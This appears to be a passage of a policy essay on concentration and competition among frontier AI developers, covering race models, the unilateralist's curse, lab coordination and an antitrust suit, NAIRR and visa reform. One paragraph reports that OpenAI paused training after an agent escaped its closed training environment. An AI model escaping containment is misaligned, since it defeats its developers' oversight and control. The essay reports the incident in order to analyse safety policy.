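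s = µ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, cutting corners never pays and the teams choose complete safety.

With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, five teams choose a safety level of 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Two teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity still at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

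| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams, the most capable one is rarely weak.

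The bottom row is probably closest to frontier developers' situation, because they know roughly how good their rivals' public models are, although they can't see unreleased ones. In that row, five teams are more dangerous than two at either value of µ. But nobody has measured µ or e for AI, so the model is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

The model also counts only one kind of harm, so if the winner's AI works and the winner uses it to take over a country, the outcome counts as a success. It also treats safety purely as a handicap, although customers and researchers may prefer a careful company. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, adding a careful competitor could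 reduce the risk. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he accepts that a company in the lead also speeds up the field.

### One mistaken developer among many

Well-meaning developers who aren't racing can still cause a disaster if there are many of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each member relies on their own judgement, the group takes the action more often than it should, because the member who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this with an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

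Five developers might each train a model that is too dangerous to release. If each tests its model carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With two developers it would be 19%, and with ten, 65%. These figures assume that the developers make independent mistakes. If they all use the same test and it can only fail for all of them at once, the chance stays at 10% however many developers there are.

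If the five developers agreed to release such a model only when a majority thought it safe, the chance of a release would fall to about 0.9%, because at least three would have to be wrong together. With a single developer deciding, the chance is 10%. Five developers that follow a shared rule can therefore be safer than one, but only if none of them breaks it.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse affects every kind of decision-maker. A developer that knows four competent rivals have held back similar models should take this as a sign of danger and require stronger evidence of safety before releasing its own. In practice, it may not know why they held back, and a company that needs revenue can easily persuade itself that they were too cautious.

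Acting alone can also be beneficial, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that it usually is. If a danger is real and each developer independently has a 30% chance of warning the public about it, the chance of at least one warning is 30% with one developer and 83% with five.

A smaller field is also less likely to include a reckless developer. If one developer in twenty would ignore safety altogether, the chance of having at least one is about 10% in a field of two and 64% in a field of twenty. A small field is easier to inspect as well. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company has begun to do this and plans to use evaluators from several organisations. If each company needed 20 evaluators, five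 companies would need 100 and fifty would need 1,000, and that many might be hard to find.

Amodei compares these evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Dave Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Inspecting developers also does little good once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model unobserved.

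### The labs try to agree

In theory, a few developers should find it easier than many to agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way for teams to escape a dangerous equilibrium. The events of late 2026 are the first serious test of this theory among frontier developers.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the owner of xAI's models) publicly supported his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic and these three companies. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google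 made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to what they call an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also do not oppose the companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). Slowing down individually may be inadequate because, in the race model, a team that becomes safer alone is more likely to lose. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

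To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Publicly supporting the same idea may not count as one, because American antitrust law lets rivals reach the same decision independently. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, since lawyers may advise companies not to discuss how fast to develop AI. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for one.

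OpenAI's own proposal, made on 30 November, is that labs should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. It suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

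The choice of measure matters because companies will look for ways around it. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures, but he warned that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. A lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its model in the later stage, when the model learns to solve problems and write code by trial and error.

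In the race model, competition makes teams less careful, and OpenAI's experience partly supports this. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it paused even though it had several close rivals. Evidently a company can still choose caution when that puts it at a competitive disadvantage, at least if it has billions of dollars in reserve and has had an embarrassing incident.

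The proposals also don't require fewer companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, while asking rivals to accept a common limit. This would keep the benefits of having several developers and remove some of the pressure to race, but the limit would have to cover everyone near the frontier. If the four American companies stopped improving their models and Moonshot continued at its recent pace, it would catch up in about three months. It might take longer, because following is easier than leading, but an agreement that excluded China would still not last long. Amodei's third step is coordination with China, and he expects compliance to be hard to verify.

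A slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. If each new limit requires expensive proof of safety, a new lab will find it harder to catch up, and the agreement to slow down will itself increase concentration.

### Money, people, topics or control

These arguments depend on different kinds of concentration, and the three channels don't produce all of them.

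| Argument | What has to be concentrated | Contribution of the three channels |
|---|---|---|
| A small group could seize power | Control of a model far ahead of the others | Venture investors accept founder control, but the lead depends mostly on computing |
| Many systems could fail together | Topics, meaning training methods | University funding may add a little, and developers also copy each other |
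| Outside experts could become too few or too dependent | People, and control of access | Company hiring draws experts away from universities, and developers decide who sees their models |
| Companies could shape their own regulation | Money | Venture capital gives new labs money to lobby, which Google and Meta already had |
| Fewer rivals would cut fewer corners | Control of frontier development | Venture capital has mostly worked against this by funding rivals |
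| Fewer developers would make fewer dangerous releases | Control over releases | Venture capital adds decision-makers, while visa costs may keep a few small labs out |

Venture capital therefore makes a race more likely and a single dominant developer less likely. Which effect matters more depends on how close the developers are in capability. A fifth company level with the leaders gives all of them a stronger reason to hurry, but also makes it harder for anyone to gain exclusive access to a dangerous ability. A company two years behind has little effect on either, though it could still release something harmful.

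The H-1B may matter more for what employees can say than for the number of developers. Much of what the public knows about harms inside Meta comes from staff who leaked documents or went to Congress. A researcher on an H-1B who loses her job after such a disclosure has to find another sponsor quickly, and other AI companies may not want to hire her. She risks more than an American colleague would, whether there are four frontier developers or twenty. Nobody has measured whether visa holders at AI companies report dangers less often.

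## Measures that could widen who builds frontier AI

A new company needs billions of dollars to train frontier models. Most of the measures that governments and researchers have proposed would only help people build on, study or check those models, which costs far less.

### Reviewing deals with start-ups

Buyers must give advance notice only when they acquire voting shares or assets, so licence-and-hire deals are exempt, as American Action Forum, a think tank, points out. The duty also does not cover purchases of non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. Congress could extend it to licence-and-hire deals above a certain price and to large purchases of non-voting shares by a start-up's suppliers or competitors.

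In February 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal criticised deals including the $2.4 billion one in which Google hired executives from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes the officials' worry that such a deal can ruin a young company's ability to compete even though nobody buys it. Something like this happened at Inflection and Character.AI.

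*Hiring is Not a Merger*, from the technology companies' trade association CCIA, argues that these deals do not transfer ownership and control as a merger does, and that aggressive scrutiny would make it harder for start-ups to grow. Investors could indeed lose interest if the authorities stopped too many deals. In the invented example, a fund expects to get back 1.15 times its investment in a new lab, and 0.4 times the investment comes from the chance that a large company will hire the team. If the authorities stopped a quarter of such deals and the fund got nothing from them, it could still expect 1.05 times its money. If they stopped half, it could expect only 0.95 times and would not invest.

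Advance notice matters because nobody can order researchers back to a start-up they have left. The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) noted in January that regulators had not unwound any of these deals. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman told MLex (2026) that by June the agency had become better at finding them before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were sufficient. But a start-up that is running out of money may not survive a longer review.

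### Exclusive contracts and public money

Regulators could also stop a cloud provider that invests in a developer from demanding to be its only supplier or delaying the developer's own launches. FTC staff found both kinds of terms. But Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI without such a rule, once other suppliers wanted the business. A ban would help most where a developer has only one possible backer, but that backer might respond by investing less or asking for more shares.

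Ordinary start-ups have a different problem, the cost of moving to another cloud. From January 2027, the European Union's Data Act, passed in 2023, bans providers from charging customers to switch. This may not change much. In the invented example of a start-up that needs $150,000 to move, $120,000 pays engineers to rewrite and test the code. Even if the ban saved the other $30,000, the company would still need 20 months to recover its costs, down from 25, and it has cash for only 18.

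A government could add a frontier developer directly by buying shares in a new lab, lending it money, or building a cluster and renting it out cheaply. A frontier cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion, far more than governments usually spend on a research programme. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds independent non-profit research teams through a new programme called X-Labs. BCG, a consultancy, puts the programme's size at $1 billion in one place and $1.5 billion in another, and even the larger sum would buy at most half a cluster.

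There is little evidence that public funding would be enough to get a lab to the frontier. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion from private investors and has not yet reached it. Taxpayers would bear the loss if a publicly funded lab failed, and the officials choosing between teams would have less experience judging them than venture investors do. Government shareholders would also gain influence over a powerful model, which is a risk if the concern is that a president wants obedient AI. Public money makes more sense for approaches that private investors neglect, because it is less likely to pay for work they would have funded anyway.

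### The National AI Research Resource

The main American programme of public computing for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR. It gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models supplied by government agencies and companies. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. By mid-2026 it had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF is now making it permanent, and has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it. That money pays for coordination, training and an application website, not for new chips.

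*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. A researcher sends a proposal of up to three pages, at least two reviewers read it, and a committee matches successful proposals to computers. The decision takes up to three months. Users must make their results openly available.

In January 2026 the federally funded machines on offer had 1,360 H100-generation processors (the sum of counts given by Dahan and colleagues) and a larger number of older ones. Those 1,360 amount to 1.4% of a frontier cluster, and they are spread across five systems that other scientists also use. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October.

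Horizon, a much larger machine at the University of Texas at Austin, is about to enter full service. It has 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors and opened to early users on 17 November 2026, according to TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026). It is the centrepiece of the $457 million facility that NSF is paying for, and NAIRR's users are meant to benefit from it. If each processor performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about two and a half times as many as an H100, the whole machine would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level. If a final run takes only a tenth of the computing behind a model, the whole project would occupy Horizon for about eight years, and no professor will have sole use of the machine for even a month.

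BCG guesses that about ten universities worldwide could compete with the leading companies at the frontier. That guess looks optimistic, since universities on their own produced only one notable model in 2025. State governments are adding computing capacity through projects such as New York's Empire AI, which several universities share. But BCG warns that a $100 million cluster could be obsolete within three years.

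NAIRR depends partly on gifts from the companies that academics might want to study. Nvidia pledged $24 million of cloud computing and Microsoft $20 million, according to NSF. By January 2026 the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause". Some gifts were limited to particular topics. Anthropic offered its model to ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credits for work on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Companies that supply computing have seats on the committee that matches projects to computing resources, though applicants who want only government computers can ask to be hidden from those companies.

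Congress could make NAIRR less dependent by giving it its own budget. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would put the programme into law, with a free tier for researchers and access for small businesses that have received federal funding, but it does not specify an amount of money. According to MeriTalk, lawmakers first proposed such an act in July 2023, and a House committee has since approved its own version. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists a trade association of large technology companies among the endorsers, so industry does not seem to regard NAIRR as a threat.

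### What disclosure did for medicine

Requiring researchers to name their funders takes almost no effort, but many don't name them now. Meta's research website lists more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge the company's funding. This compares people with papers, and most academics write several papers, so the true gap may be wider. Some researchers named a company as their funder and then declared that they had no competing interests.

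Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask about funding several times during publication, share a database of conflicts of interest and retract papers whose authors hide them. They also want company experiments on people to need approval from ethics boards, as academic ones do.

Medicine has required disclosure of funding for decades, but studies funded by drug companies still report more favourable results than other studies. Disclosure lets readers discount a study, but it doesn't change whom the companies fund. Makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe, and many of those scientists became leaders of their field. The funding would still have biased the field if everyone had declared every payment.

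Registration, in which researchers state in advance what they will measure, may have done more. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when registration became the rule, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Better standard care may explain some of the fall, because it makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show.

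Registering research plans works less well when a company controls what researchers study. Meta and a group of academics registered their plans for research on the 2020 American election. Around that time, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not mention when they published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

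### Separating donors from projects

Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let independent scientists choose the projects. Two older institutions show why that independence matters. American tobacco companies set up a research council with its own scientific board in 1954, but the companies' lawyers picked some of the projects, and a legal settlement with the states closed the council in 1998. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received about half its money from car makers and half from the US government since 1980. Its scientists choose the studies without input from the donors. In 2000 the institute confirmed earlier findings linking fine particles in the air to early deaths, even though the result strengthened the case for stricter rules on its donors' cars.

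If OpenAI alone paid 1% of its estimated $15 billion computing bill for 2026 into such a fund, it would contribute $150 million a year, enough for 500 grants of $300,000. Companies probably wouldn't volunteer that much for research they can't steer, so governments would have to require it. Critics would call that a tax on AI, with some justification.

Outsiders would need more than money to study real conversations with chatbots or the internals of closed models. A law could require developers to give approved researchers access, with the model staying on the developer's computers so that nobody could copy it. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. Developers can reasonably object that access endangers trade secrets and users' privacy, and that each additional person with access makes theft or leaks more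 likely.

Voluntary access to social media companies' data has sometimes gone badly for researchers. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for data. They had written several papers before they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. An access law for AI would therefore need deadlines, a way to check the data against the company's own records, and a ban on cutting off researchers who publish criticism.

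### Visa rules for small employers

Visa policy has instead been getting more restrictive. Anderson (2026) reports in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* that the administration added restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners when it renewed the $100,000 fee in September.

The cheapest reform would make it easier for H-1B workers to change jobs. The government could give workers who lose their jobs 180 days instead of 60 to find a new sponsor, and let them keep their place in the green card process from the first day. The overall effect would probably be modest, since Hunt and Xie estimate that waiting for a green card reduces job changes by about 20%. Employers would object most if they had just paid $103,265 to sponsor a worker who could leave immediately.

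Faster green cards would go further, because they remove the need for a sponsor. They would also free some H-1B places, because many PhDs need an H-1B only to gain time for their green card application, as Roach and Skrentny write in *How Visas for PhDs—And the Immigrants Who Use Them—Propel the Innovation Economy*. They estimate that 3,000 to 5,000 foreign science and engineering PhDs a year need a work visa for an industry job, at most 6% of the annual H-1B limit. Congress could exempt all of them from the lottery and the proposed fee. The government would lose at most $516 million a year in fees, out of the $8.8 billion it hopes to raise.

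A start-up visa would let founders immigrate without an employer to sponsor them. Lawmakers usually want proof that a company is serious, and the easiest proof is an investment. But a rule that required venture capital would let investors decide who may immigrate as well as who gets funded. Also accepting research grants or customers as proof would avoid that, but it would make more work for officials and create more chances for fraud.

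Companies already pay a fee towards an American training programme with each H-1B petition, and it depends on their size: $750 for those with up to 25 employees and $1,500 for larger ones. The proposed fee could work the same way, but larger companies would have to pay more to raise the same total. If small companies filed a fifth of the 85,000 petitions and paid $5,000 for each, the others would have to pay about $127,800 per petition instead of $103,265. Size is also a poor guide to need, since a lab with 20 employees may have a billion dollars. A fee based on how much money a company has raised would reflect need better but would be easier to avoid.

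The lottery could guarantee each small employer one place. About 17,250 employers had a single approval in fiscal 2025, so a guarantee for all of them would use about a fifth of the visas. A guaranteed place would help a start-up with one essential candidate more than slightly better odds would. But people would create companies just to claim the place, much as employers once entered the same person several times, so the government would have to check that each company had real staff and business.

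### The case for restricting the H-1B

Critics of the H-1B program argue that it holds down wages and should be smaller. In *H-1B Visas and Prevailing Wage Levels* (2020), Daniel Costa and Ron Hira found that employers assigned 60% of certified H-1B positions to the two lowest wage levels, both below the local median for the occupation. This shows the least the law allows employers to pay, but not what they paid or how experienced the workers were.

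John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales (2017) modelled the market for computer scientists during the internet boom in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the US*. They estimated that without the immigration of that period, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001, and 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. But consumers and technology companies gained from the immigration.

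*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, 2022) used two early visa lotteries. Companies that won extra visas barely grew, so the new workers largely replaced others. There was also some evidence that average pay fell and profits rose. This is the critics' best evidence, because chance decided which companies won. But those lotteries covered only petitions that arrived on the day the visas ran out, and the Richmond Federal Reserve study of the much larger 2007 lottery suggests the opposite.

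The wage argument is weakest for the people most likely to build frontier models. Roach and Skrentny report starting salaries of $105,000 for American PhDs and $110,000 for PhDs on H-1B visas, a gap of about 5%. A higher wage floor could therefore remove many low-paid positions without excluding most PhDs, but it would hurt start-ups that pay partly in shares unless the shares counted towards the floor. Making it easier for visa holders to change jobs should appeal to both sides, because employers would find it harder to underpay workers who can leave.

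### More developers or more researchers

Few of these measures would affect frontier training itself:

| Measure | Effect on the number of frontier developers | What it would mainly widen |
|---|---|---|
| Review of licence-and-hire deals and corporate stakes | Could keep a few teams in the race, or discourage their investors | Independent start-ups |
| Limits on exclusive cloud terms | Small while several suppliers compete | Developers' choice of supplier |
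| Public investment | Could add one for several billion dollars | Approaches that investors neglect |
| NAIRR | None at its present size | Academic research and training |
| Disclosure and pooled funds | None | Research topics and trust in results |
| Guaranteed access | None | Oversight |
| Faster green cards and a start-up visa | Slow, through a few founders | Hiring by start-ups |
| Lower fees and reserved places for small employers | Very small | Applications built on others' models |

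Adding frontier developers could make AI more dangerous, since developers in Armstrong and colleagues' race model usually take fewer safety precautions when they have more competitors. But the European Union's competition chief thinks rivalry reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. AI companies have asked the American government for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together. The administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

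More independent researchers need not intensify the race to build frontier AI. A professor who finds a dangerous flaw in a model gains by publishing it, whichever company is ahead, and she has no product to rush out. Some academic work speeds up development, because any lab can use better training methods once they are published. Public funders who want safety without more racing would therefore favour research on testing and oversight over research on new training methods.

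A government that still wanted another frontier developer could pay for the new lab's computing in instalments, releasing each one only after outside evaluators had tested the latest model. The lab would add to the competition, but it would lose its computing if it skimped on testing.
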